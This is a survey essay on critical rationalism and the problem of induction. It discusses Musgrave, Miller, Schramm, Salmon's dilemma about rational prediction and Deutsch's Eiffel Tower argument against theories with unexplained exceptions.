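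He proposes treating such principles as attempts to say what we mean by "reasonable", and testing them against cases on which we agree. This gives critics a definite way to challenge them, but it also raises Hume's question again. Someone could agree that we call a belief reasonable when it fits the record of tests, and still ask why they should want beliefs of that kind rather than beliefs chosen by throwing dice. If the principle only describes how we use a word, it can't provide a reason.

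Musgrave defends the principle by applying it to itself. He argues that it has withstood criticism better than its rivals, so it is reasonable to believe it. He admits that this is circular, but argues that every general principle of reasonable belief faces the same three possibilities:

- It meets its own standard, which is circular.
- It meets only some other standard. Believing it is then unreasonable by its own standard, and we have to ask what supports the other one.
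- It meets no standard, so it is not reasonable to believe it at all.

Musgrave doesn't regard it as a merit for a principle to meet its own standard. The principle "It is reasonable to believe anything said in a paper by Alan Musgrave" would do so if he asserted it in a paper, yet he calls it crazy.

Mayo replies that a principle can apply to itself and still have other support. She imagines a catalogue of books in print, with advice on its first page to believe whatever is in the catalogue. The advice applies to itself, but one can also find out how carefully the compilers checked with publishers. Musgrave answers that this advice is only about books. He would choose between a careful catalogue and a sloppy one by looking for errors in both, and so would be applying his own principle. His three possibilities apply only to a principle meant to be the sole standard of reasonable belief.

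He seems to be right about principles of that kind. If a second standard could make it reasonable to believe such a principle, the principle would not be the only standard. But a circular argument doesn't support any of the rival principles, even though they all rely on one. Even if nobody has refuted Musgrave's principle, only someone who already accepts it will count that as a reason to believe it.

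Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, thinks that Musgrave has reintroduced a problem that Popper had avoided. An older kind of rationalist said that we should accept only what argument or experience justifies. No one can justify this rule without assuming that argument and experience matter, so anyone who follows it has to give it up. Popper replaced it with a willingness to listen to criticism, which people can adopt without first justifying it.

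Miller supports this with a logical difference between arguing for a view and arguing against it. We learn nothing from an argument *for* a view that assumes the view, because the conclusion was among the premises. But an argument *against* a view can properly assume it, because if the assumption leads to a contradiction, then it or another assumption is false. So we can use reasoning to criticize reasoning, but not to justify it. Miller therefore asks what is wrong with being open to criticism, not what justifies it. This avoids the circularity, but it gives people who prefer to be dogmatic no reason to change.

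### A best theory that has barely been tested

Suppose a new disease appears, and doctors think of two explanations, a virus and a poisonous mould. One quick test counts against the mould. The virus is now the best corroborated hypothesis, although hardly anyone has tried to refute it. Mayo raises this sort of case against Musgrave, because being the best of a poorly tested group is no great achievement.

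Musgrave replies that a hypothesis nobody has seriously criticised hasn't withstood serious criticism, so his principle doesn't support believing it. He also objects to Mayo's alternative, that a severe test warrants only the claim it probed. Since no test probes everything a large theory implies, he thinks she can never say which large theories to believe. That is a limitation of her account, but it doesn't settle what the doctors should think about the virus after a single test.

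Schramm accepts the idea behind Musgrave's principle, and compares it to testing software. Programmers try the nastiest tricks they can think of to make a program fail. If it keeps working, they have not proved that it contains no mistakes, but they are right to trust it up to a point. He then criticises the principle with two cases:

- Someone believes the best corroborated hypothesis without knowing anything about the tests. They may have hit on it by luck, so they don't deserve to be called reasonable.
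- Someone knows that a hypothesis is the best corroborated so far, and that the evidence is still meagre, but believes it almost without doubt. This is plainly irrational.

He deals with them by requiring people to know a hypothesis's record and to match the firmness of their belief to the severity of attempts to refute the hypothesis. The doctors may therefore lean slightly towards the virus. He doesn't identify firmness with probability, because anyone who gives a hypothesis a low probability must give its negation a high one, whereas someone without evidence may want to affirm neither.

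Schramm thinks the amended principle is a form of what he calls "Good Old Induction". The economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, both leading theorists of induction, also held that people should believe a hypothesis as firmly as the evidence supports it. They measured support by probability, while Schramm measures it by corroboration, a difference he considers minor. He concludes that critical rationalists must either accept a kind of induction or admit that they have no solution to Hume's problem.

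Critics have often objected to Musgrave that Popper must tacitly rely on induction somewhere. A critic might say that past tests are a reason to believe a theory only if the future will resemble the past. Musgrave replies that this objection tacitly assumes the premise of Hume's that Musgrave rejects. We would need the uniformity of nature to show that the theory is true or probable. Musgrave claims only that it is reasonable to believe the theory, and this follows by deduction from his principle and the record of tests.

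Being deductive doesn't help Musgrave's argument much, since any inference becomes deductive if one adds a suitable premise. But his added premise is about when people believe reasonably, not about nature, so he can answer the accusation that he secretly relies on the uniformity of nature. This doesn't fully answer Schramm's objection that Musgrave ends up approving the same beliefs as an inductivist. A doctor who reasonably believes that the bacterium causes ulcers may, as Gadenne notes, also believe what follows from it, including predictions about patients nobody has treated yet.

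Musgrave could concede the word "induction" to Schramm and still disagree with Keynes and Carnap about what tests achieve. But on his view, a reason to believe something need not make it more likely to be true, which is what most people want from a reason. Schramm faces a difficulty too. If evidence that supports a hypothesis makes it more likely to be true, he has to answer Hume. If it doesn't, his firmer beliefs are no better connected with the truth than Musgrave's.

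The principle also has difficulty with invented rivals, such as the hypothesis that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. If only tests count, people who have seen swans only in Raleigh should suspend judgement about swans elsewhere, and someone could invent a similar rival to any theory. Musgrave can reply that serious criticism includes more than tests, and that this hypothesis fails because its exception is arbitrary. Deutsch's marks of a bad explanation would work well for this kind of criticism. But Musgrave would then have to say that we have a reason not to believe bad explanations, whereas Deutsch uses the marks only to decide what to criticise and replace.

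### Miller's case for doing without reasons

Miller thinks Musgrave expects something from logic that it cannot provide. Even a valid argument never obliges anyone to accept its conclusion. If *A* entails *C*, the only logical error is to accept *A* while not accepting *C*, and a person can avoid it by giving up *A*. He therefore treats adopting a theory as a free act, which reason neither requires nor forbids. He thinks people are unreasonable only if they keep a theory after it has failed to withstand serious criticism. He describes human knowledge as mostly "unjustified untrue unbelief", reversing the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

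To learn from experience on these terms, scientists must be able to get something from a test without getting a reason to believe anything. Miller thinks that they can. Let *e* be a report that contradicts theory *A* but not theory *C*, and suppose that *e* is true. Then *A* is false, which leaves two possibilities:

| *A* | *C* | Which is better with respect to truth? |
|---|---|---|
| False | True | *C* |
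| False | False | Neither |

*A* is not better in either case. So if we prefer truth to falsehood, we should not prefer *A* to *C*. Miller credits Colin Howson with making this point in 1984. The argument is deductive and contains no claims about belief, corroboration or the future.

Miller's argument also establishes very little. It doesn't follow that we should prefer *C*, which may be false too. The argument doesn't apply when people care about closeness to the truth, since a false theory may be nearly right. Nor does it give a reason to choose between two unrefuted theories. Gadenne thinks it would be unreasonable to prefer a newly invented hypothesis to one that has passed many tests, but Miller's argument doesn't imply this, because both hypotheses are unrefuted and either may be true.

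Schramm argues that even this modest advice does not follow. He goes through the premises in Miller's earlier statement of the argument:

1. *T*₁ has been refuted.
2. *T*₂ has not.
3. Truth is preferable to falsehood.

These are not enough, because *T*₁ may be true if the test report was wrong, and *T*₂ may be false. Miller's text supplies two more:

4. A refuted theory is false, given that the test statements are true.
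5. An unrefuted theory may be true.

It now follows that *T*₁ should not be preferred to *T*₂ *if the test statements are true*. Schramm calls this mocking advice. We can never establish that the test statements are true, so we can never find out whether the advice applies. Changing the condition to "if scientists have provisionally accepted the test statements" doesn't repair the argument. It makes the fourth premise false, because a theory that contradicts a provisionally accepted statement may still be true.

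Miller answers that the logic does not depend on whether the report *e* is justified. He is right, since a deduction can start from a guess. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) adds that scientists can test observation statements too, and may later reject one they had accepted. Physicists came to reject OPERA's first report about neutrinos in this way.

People often follow advice that depends on a condition they can't establish. A driver who hears "If the bridge is closed, take the ferry" may guess that the bridge is closed and head for the ferry. Schramm would say that the driver acts reasonably only if it was reasonable to believe that the bridge was closed. Miller would say that the driver made a guess, and can look at the bridge if anyone questions the guess. So Schramm has shown that nobody can use Miller's advice without taking some report as true, but this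 doesn't settle their original disagreement about whether doing so requires a reason.

Schramm has a more general argument that scientists pursue truth rationally only if they rationally believe that their method is a good one. He imagines scientists who propose bold theories and test them severely, as Popper recommended, but only because a fortune teller told them to. Even if the method happens to lead towards the truth, he denies that these scientists are pursuing truth rationally. He adds that Popper's comparison of scientific method with the rules of chess conceals the need for such a belief. Some rules define chess, such as how a bishop moves, and people follow them simply to play. Advice about playing *well* depends on a hypothesis about what helps to win. If "Do not protect theories from refutation" is a rule of the first kind, nobody has a reason to play that game rather than another.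 If it is advice, Schramm thinks we need reasons to believe that it works.

Miller accepts the distinction but replies that chess tactics are about the position on the board, not the player's state of mind, so a strong move is strong whoever suggested it. This is a good defence of judging methods without considering what anyone is thinking, and the fortune teller does not make the scientists' tests any less severe. But Schramm was asking whether the *scientists* are rational, which is hard to answer without considering why they do what they do. Miller can still assess theories and methods, but he gives up most of what people ordinarily mean by calling a person reasonable.

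### Whether this is scepticism

Musgrave wrote that if Miller has interpreted critical rationalism correctly, it is another name for irrationalism. Gadenne argues more precisely that if we reject every kind of justification, believing any statement is exactly as justified as believing its negation. That is the position of the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, and Gadenne thinks calling criticism "rationality" does not help unless we explain how criticism makes some beliefs more acceptable than others.

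Miller can accept the first step. On his view neither belief has any justification, but one may still stand up to criticism better than the other. He also wants people to make bold claims about the world and try to refute them, rather than suspend judgement and live untroubled by the question, as the Pyrrhonians did. The label therefore fits his view of reasons for belief but not his view of inquiry.

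Gadenne's other arguments are harder to dismiss. One is that people do not choose their beliefs. Nobody can decide not to believe in the table in front of them, and someone who sees *A* regularly lead to *B* in a controlled experiment will come to believe that it does. Since we will have beliefs anyway, it is natural to ask which are reasonable. Miller leaves this to each person's judgement, and thinks that reason can help only by exposing mistakes.

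He also suspects that those who reject all justification rely on unstated assumptions, for example, that criticism helps to detect falsehoods. He grants that one could consistently recommend criticism without promising anything about where it leads. But critical rationalists tell others to state their assumptions so that they can be criticised, and he thinks critical rationalists should do the same.

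Miller could do this without changing his mind about justification, by stating the assumption as a conjecture. Rowbottom and Bueno take a similar position in *Why advocate pancritical rationalism?*, where they argue that a critical rationalist may accept that certain procedures track the truth without having any justification for accepting it. Philosophers call a view of justification *externalist* if it makes justification depend on whether a procedure actually works, not on whether its user can show that it does. A good thermometer, for example, gives correct readings even if its owner doesn't know how it works. Rowbottom and Bueno suggest that critical rationalists try to find out which sources and methods suit which inquiries. Gadenne demands both a stated assumption and a reason to believe it, and this position meets only the first demand.

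### Why believe that the theory is true

Sankey asks why, even if Musgrave were right about reasonable belief, surviving criticism should make it reasonable to believe that a theory is *true*. A constructive empiricist could follow all of Musgrave's advice about testing and still believe only that the theory is right about what people can observe without instruments. For example, the bacterium that causes ulcers is too small to see without a microscope, so a constructive empiricist might believe only that ulcers behave as if it existed. Sankey finds nothing in the idea of criticism that rules this out.

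Musgrave answers that "It is raining" explains why the streets are wet, but "Everything is as if it were raining" does not. Similarly, the bacterium explains why antibiotics cure ulcers, but the claim that everything is as if there were a bacterium does not. So if it is reasonable to believe the best explanation, it is reasonable to believe in the bacterium. Musgrave concedes that someone could consistently refuse to believe best explanations. His realism therefore needs a second principle, which he defends, like the first, by saying that it has withstood criticism.

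Sankey thinks this is not enough, because we have to say something about the world to explain why our methods should lead to truths about it. In 1974, Lakatos similarly asked Popper for a principle connecting a theory's corroboration with its closeness to the truth. Without one, Lakatos thought, Popper was offering scepticism together with praise for the game of science. Popper replied that we may *guess* that the better corroborated theory is nearer to the truth.

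Sankey discusses two ways of making the connection. Hilary Kornblith argues that things belong to natural kinds whose properties occur together. Pure copper, for instance, always melts at about 1,085 degrees Celsius and conducts electricity well, so we can learn a lot about the rest from a few samples. Nicholas Rescher argues from practice that, although a false belief may occasionally help someone succeed, a method that regularly produced errors could hardly keep working for vulnerable creatures in a world indifferent to them.

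Musgrave objects that such explanations are circular. We believe in natural kinds because of what science has discovered, so we can't use them to show that its methods are trustworthy. He thinks Sankey has confused two problems. One is to show that theories which pass our tests are true, or mostly true, which Musgrave considers as insoluble as Hume's problem. The other is to show that it is reasonable to believe them, which he thinks his principle solves. Sankey can explain why our methods work if the world is as we think it is, and a realist should welcome that explanation. But Sankey can't offer it to someone who doubts that the world is like that, unless he gives up Musgrave's rejection of induction.

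Musgrave thinks it can be reasonable to use an unreliable method, just as it can be reasonable to believe something false. But he thinks people should stop using a method once they discover that it is unreliable. He once wrote that critical rationalists deny that their method is reliable, and Mayo took him at his word. He has since withdrawn the remark, and says only that they don't have to prove the method reliable before using it.

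This means that the history of science could count against his principle. He agrees that if most of the theories that had best survived criticism turned out to be false, this would be a severe criticism of believing such theories, but he thinks nobody has shown that most of them did. Aristotle, Galileo and Newton were wrong about large matters, but many smaller claims that followed from their theories are true. He also holds that a false theory can succeed because part of it is true. "All swans are white" is false, but it works for birdwatchers in Europe because all European swans are white.

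The reply works less well for the theories that Popper and Deutsch care about most. General relativity and quantum theory have both survived severe criticism, but they contradict each other, so a physicist who knows this can't reasonably believe both. Believing only their predictions would avoid the contradiction but leave out the explanations. Miller and Deutsch avoid this difficulty because they don't ask the physicist to believe either theory, only to work with both and look for their flaws. But if the physicist asks how much of the two theories it is reasonable to believe in the meantime, Miller and Deutsch can only reply that physics doesn't need an answer.

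## Relying on a theory when deciding what to do

A physicist can work on two theories without believing either, but a patient has to decide whether to take a drug. Popper called the question of which theory to act on the *pragmatic problem of induction*. Many critics think his philosophy fails to solve this problem, even if it succeeds as an account of research.

### Salmon's dilemma

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, pressed this criticism from the 1960s onwards. His *Rational Prediction* (1981) begins with a boy holding a helium balloon on an aeroplane about to take off. A physicist across the aisle predicted that the balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. A flight attendant bet a miniature bottle of Scotch that it wouldn't, and lost. Air is heavier than helium, so it presses towards the back of the cabin and pushes the balloon forward.

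The result refuted the theory that everything free to move in an accelerating cabin moves to the back. The theory's false prediction was as useful to anyone testing it as a true one would have been, though all the flight attendant got from it was a lost bet. Popper's account of science deals well with tests, but Salmon wanted to know what it offers people who need a prediction to come true.

A prediction requires a general law and a description of present circumstances. Popper excludes laws that observation has refuted, but countless others remain, and they lead to different predictions about tomorrow. The philosopher John Worrall, in *Why both Popper and Watkins fail to solve the problem of induction*, imagines someone who claims that the acceleration of falling bodies will soon start to grow as the cube of the time of fall. No fall observed so far contradicts this claim. Yet Worrall thinks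 it would be criminally irresponsible to encourage passengers to board an aeroplane designed on that assumption.

Popper would tell the designer to use the best corroborated law. Salmon's objection is a dilemma:

- If corroboration only reports how a law did in past tests, nothing follows from it about which law will predict correctly tomorrow. It then gives the designer no reason to prefer one prediction to another.
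- If corroboration does give the designer a reason, past success is a reason to expect future success. That is induction, which Popper rejected.

Salmon was not asking for a guarantee. His complaint was that Popper had provided no rational basis at all for the choice.

### Popper's answer

Popper insisted that corroboration describes only a theory's past performance, and tried to show that this does no harm. In 1974 he argued that we should not *rely* on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true or reliable. But we should *prefer* the best tested theory as a basis for action, because we have to choose, and this is the theory that looks best after critical discussion. He knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion.

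Salmon replied that a theory can only be best for some purpose. Critical discussion may identify the best theory for explaining things, but Popper had denied that its results indicate how a theory will perform in future. Popper had also written that a practical belief in the results of science is not irrational, because no method is more rational. Salmon answered that, if Hume's sceptic is right and every method equally lacks justification, one could say the same of believing the predictions in fortune cookies.

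John Watkins, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, had suggested another argument. Suppose someone must act on one of two theories, and the possible gains and losses do not favour either. Watkins thought it rational to choose the better corroborated theory, since the person "has nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that the person could toss a coin, or pick the theory whose statement contains fewer letters. If Watkins meant that there is nothing else *rational* to go on, he had assumed what he needed to show, that it is rational to go on corroboration.

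Popper also tried considering the proposed action instead of the choice of theory. He argued that rational people want their proposals to survive criticism, and their critics will use the best tested theories, so a proposal made without considering those theories will fail. He anticipated the question of why critics should use modern medicine rather than phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. He answered that we should adopt critical methods that have withstood severe criticism. But this repeats his first answer, with methods in place of theories, so Salmon's question applies to it too.

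Salmon's best point is that anyone who recommends the rule "Act on the best corroborated theory" has to say what is good about it. He granted that a report of past tests implies nothing about the future, but argued that the rule determines which predictions people act on. He compared the rule to a "No smoking" notice, which makes no prediction but may affect whether anyone smokes in the room.

Salmon suspected that Popper relied on a belief in the uniformity of nature, because Popper had written that a realist necessarily believes in regularities. Critical Rationalism's 2010 blog post *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* replies that realism is one more conjecture, and that believing in regularities does not commit anyone to inferring them from observations. This clears Popper of the charge, but it also means that his realism can't help the aeroplane designer, because Worrall's strange law of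 falling bodies describes a regularity too.

### Using theories to rule out actions

Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, rejects Salmon's objection but thinks Popper's writings contributed to the confusion. He thinks it is a mistake to suppose that people act on the basis of theories and so must choose a theory before choosing an action. In his view, someone proposes an action and others use theories to find out what is wrong with it. An engineer cannot learn how to design a pump from the law of the conservation of energy, but can use it to rule out any pump that would run without power. A decision therefore requires criticism of the proposals, but no reason in favour of the one that survives.

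Miller's lecture *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007) applies this to choosing a headache treatment. Aspirin has passed many tests, and nobody has tried macaroons made of mackerel and marmalade. Miller says that neither treatment is in the least justified, and that preferring aspirin for its past success "looks horribly like an appeal to induction". He suspects instead that what we know of biochemistry rules out the macaroons.

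Havlík (2018), in *David Miller a racionalita bez „dobrých důvodů“?*, argues that doing without good reasons altogether is too radical, and that Popper did not do so. He thinks we can regard all our knowledge as hypothetical and still have good reasons for our decisions. This is partly a dispute about words. Most people would call "It would poison you" a good reason not to eat something, while Miller would call it an argument against eating it. But Miller adds that the premises of such an argument have no justification, and Salmon could ask why anyone should act on them.

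Miller also recommends caution in practical matters and prefers proposals whose unwanted consequences people can undo. This is sensible, but following it still requires predictions. Salmon mentions the scientists who started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, and had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction. They could slow or stop it by pushing in rods of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They could therefore undo a mistake, but only if cadmium went on absorbing neutrons.

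Miller admits that critical rationalists have no well-developed account of practical decisions, and he finds cases that involve frequencies especially hard. Suppose tests have shown that aspirin clears 99% of headaches and macaroons clear 2%. Neither figure implies that the treatment will or won't clear today's headache, and no theory rules out either treatment.

Miller tentatively suggests an explanation based on insurance. People who insure a suitcase against loss can plan as if it will arrive, because they will be compensated if it doesn't. Insuring against its arrival, and planning as if it will go missing, would cost much more, because most suitcases arrive. Thrifty people buy the cheaper policy, and so assume that the more frequent outcome will happen. Miller has grave doubts about this explanation and invites others to say what is wrong with it. One problem is that the policy is cheap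 only because the insurer expects suitcases to go on arriving about as often as before, and Salmon was asking what makes that expectation rational.

### Stepping off the tower

Worrall illustrated the problem with a character at the top of the Eiffel Tower who decides to jump instead of taking the lift, and expects to float down. Deutsch answered him in *The Fabric of Reality* with a dialogue set in the same place. Let *G* be the accepted theory of gravity, together with what we know about air, bodies and concrete. Let *F* be the theory that *G* holds, except that this one person floats after stepping off a high place.

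The top platform is 276 metres up. According to *G*, the person will hit the ground after about nine seconds at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, whereas according to *F* they will float. The person has never stepped off a high place before, so *F* matches *G* on every observation anyone has made. Any experiment that refuted a rival of *G* also refuted a rival of *F*. If corroboration depends only on the results of tests, *F* is as well corroborated as *G*.

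*Salmon on rational prediction* (2020), Alan Forrester's defence of Popper on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, raises a similar case. A commenter objects that, on Popper's view, someone choosing between taking a lift and jumping out of a window might as well toss a coin. Forrester answers that an unrefuted theory implies that the jump may injure them, and that the idea that it won't is refuted because it is incompatible with that theory. But a believer in *F* could use the same argument to "refute" the idea that the jump is dangerous, since no experiment has refuted *F* either.

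Miller's approach seems to do better at first. *G* rules out stepping off, and neither *G* nor *F* rules out the lift, so the lift survives. But anyone can invent a third theory, *H*, which also agrees with every past observation:

| Theory | Stepping off | Taking the lift |
|---|---|---|
| *G*: ordinary gravity | Fatal | Safe |
| *F*: this person floats | Safe | Safe |
| *H*: this person floats, and from today lifts kill their passengers | Safe | Fatal |

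If people may use all three theories as criticism, the theories rule out both ways down. Somebody therefore has to rule out some of the theories before using the rest to rule out actions, and past tests have not ruled out any of them.

Deutsch rules out *F* as a bad explanation because it takes over the explanation in *G* and adds an exception that it doesn't explain. According to general relativity, unsupported things approach the Earth because spacetime is curved. If one person does not, either curvature is not the explanation or something is holding that person up. Holding up a person of 70 kilograms would take an upward force of about 690 newtons. What would exert it? Would the person's clothes float too, or would they drag the person down? If everything the person held on to floated, the aeroplanes they have travelled in could have stayed up with their engines off. Each answer undermines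 some other explanation that was satisfactory before. A feather's unusually slow fall raises no such problem, because the air explains it.

Deutsch's opponent in the dialogue objects that the two theories are symmetrical, using an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a language with the verb "to x-fall", which means to float for this person and to fall for anything else, *F* becomes "All unsupported things x-fall", and *G* needs an exception. Deutsch replies that the exception in *F* is physical, whatever words people use. A native speaker who fell past the floating person would still notice the difference and envy them. Physicists who spoke the language would want to know why this person behaved unlike everything else.

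This is a good reply because Deutsch detects unexplained exceptions by asking what a theory explains. Goodman's example shows that we can't detect them from a theory's grammar. But *F* doesn't explain why this person differs from everyone else, whatever language we state it in.

It also gives Popper's followers a way to prefer *G* to *F* without counting successes, which a record of tests could not provide. In 1997 Deutsch went further and said that argument can *justify* relying on a theory, though only tentatively, and he criticised the Popperians who deny that there is any justification. By 2016 he had dropped this language and wrote only that we rightly expect the predictions of our best theories to hold, in his special sense of "expect". This change does not affect his case against *F*.

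### Why expect the better explained theory to hold next time

The person at the railing may agree that *F* is a bad explanation and still ask why that makes stepping off dangerous. Deutsch admits early in his chapter that a bad explanation may be true, and that our best theory may fail in a case where we rely on it. He adds that no valid reasoning can prove that such failures are even unlikely. Yet he later says that theories with unexplained anomalies are "less likely than their rivals to make true predictions". He can consistently hold this as a conjecture, but by his own account he can't prove it.

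His opponent suspects that this conjecture is a principle of induction. Deutsch denies this, because the conjecture does not treat the future differently from the past. It would apply equally to a theory that made an unexplained exception for something in the past. Assuming that the future will resemble the past would not help either, because *F* also implies that it will. According to *F*, this person has always been someone who would float.

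The same point answers a commenter on the 2010 blog post who suggests that a Popperian could conjecture that past regularities will continue and then use induction freely. People can't use that conjecture until they know which regularities it refers to, and they need theories like *G* to know that.

Deutsch doesn't infer future success from past success, so Salmon's charge that he relies on induction fails. But Salmon could still ask, without mentioning the past, what connects explaining well with predicting correctly. Deutsch answers that we can't separate a theory's predictions from its explanation. *G* implies what will happen to anyone who steps off tomorrow, and removing that implication would spoil its account of why things fall. Someone who uses *G* to understand falling therefore can't allow an exception at the railing. This is true, but it shows only what to expect *if* the explanation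 is right.

In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton (2024) thinks Popper's project was bound to fail because science cannot do without induction. He defends a *material* theory of induction, on which facts about a subject, rather than a universal rule, justify inductions about it. Like Deutsch, he would have the person at the railing consult what we know about gravity instead of a general principle about the future. But they disagree about whether evidence supports that knowledge or has only eliminated its rivals.

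Forrester complains that Salmon wanted a justification that nobody can have. His commenter replies that Salmon was criticising Popper's solution, not defending induction. The commenter is right about Salmon's argument, which would hold even if nobody had a better solution. But if nobody can show that any way of choosing theories is likely to succeed, Popper's view is no worse than the alternatives in this respect.

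### Whether rational action needs rational belief

Schramm holds that nobody can act or decide rationally without rational beliefs, a thesis he calls the *primacy of theoretical rationality*. His argument about scientists who test theories only because a fortune teller told them to depends on this thesis. On his definition, a method is good for some aim if using it makes success more likely than not using it, whether or not anyone knows this. But anyone who uses the method rationally must rationally believe that it is good.

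Suppose two people at the top of the tower take the lift, one because of what they know about gravity and the other because a fortune teller told them to. Both get down safely. On Schramm's view, only the first can have acted rationally. Even if the second sincerely believed that fortune tellers give good advice, the choice would not be rational, because that belief is not rational either.

Miller replies that we can judge a method without considering its users' thoughts. This is enough for judging the lift, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two passengers.

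Popper's idea that rationality is readiness to accept criticism suggests a better reply. If the fortune teller had recommended the railing, the second passenger would have climbed over it despite any argument about gravity, while the first would have listened to such an argument. The passengers differ in how they would respond to an objection, and one can describe that difference without saying that either has a justified belief.

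Schramm would ask why listening to objections is a good way to stay alive. A Popperian can conjecture that it is, and invite criticism of the conjecture. The first passenger probably believes this conjecture too, so belief still has a role in rational action. But the Popperian denies that the passenger must justify the belief before acting rationally on it. Meeting Schramm's requirement would not make the passenger any safer, since Schramm allows that the critical method may in fact be no better than tossing coins, even if we rationally believe that it is good.

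### Permission without a requirement

In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (*Organon F*, 2020), Danny Frederick argues that Popper's practical advice contradicts his theory of knowledge. Popper advised people to act on the best tested theory, but he also encouraged scientists to try to refute it, which means trying to bring about something the theory rules out. Frederick thinks that *requiring* people to act on the best tested theory makes sense only if we assume the theory will keep succeeding, so Popper had inadvertently relied on induction. He proposes instead that reason permits us both to act on our best tested theories, because they may be true, and to act against them, because they may be false.

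He gives two examples of people who succeeded by acting against accepted theory. Galileo built a telescope although, according to Frederick, the most advanced theory of optics ruled one out, and Edison made an electric light that scientists had thought impossible. The first example is weaker than it looks, because Galileo had heard that people in the Netherlands had already made telescopes, so he had grounds for doubting any theory that ruled them out.

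The contradiction is doubtful too. Someone who tests the law of falling bodies by dropping weights from a tower still keeps people out from underneath, treating the law as true even though the test might refute it. Both are sensible because, as Salmon points out, predictions have two uses. A prediction used to test a theory can be useful even if it is false, but one used to keep people safe needs to be true. Popper could therefore tell scientists to attack their best theory and tell everyone, including scientists, to use it when their safety depends on the result.

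Frederick's solution avoids Salmon's dilemma in the sense that nobody can accuse him of induction, since he accepts that past tests give no reason to prefer one prediction to another and gives up the rule that Salmon wanted Popper to defend. But he also accepts the result that Salmon regarded as disastrous, that reason does not favour either prediction. The person on the tower may take the lift, but Frederick's principle also allows them to step off. He sensibly remarks that anyone who wants to refute Galileo's law of free fall can find other ways than jumping from a tenth-storey window, but his principle doesn't explain why they should use them.

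He could explain it by adding Miller's requirement that an action survive criticism and Deutsch's objection to theories like *F*. An action would then be reasonable only if nobody had an unanswered objection to it, so stepping off would be unreasonable. But this would again be a rule about which predictions to act on, and Salmon would ask what is good about following it.
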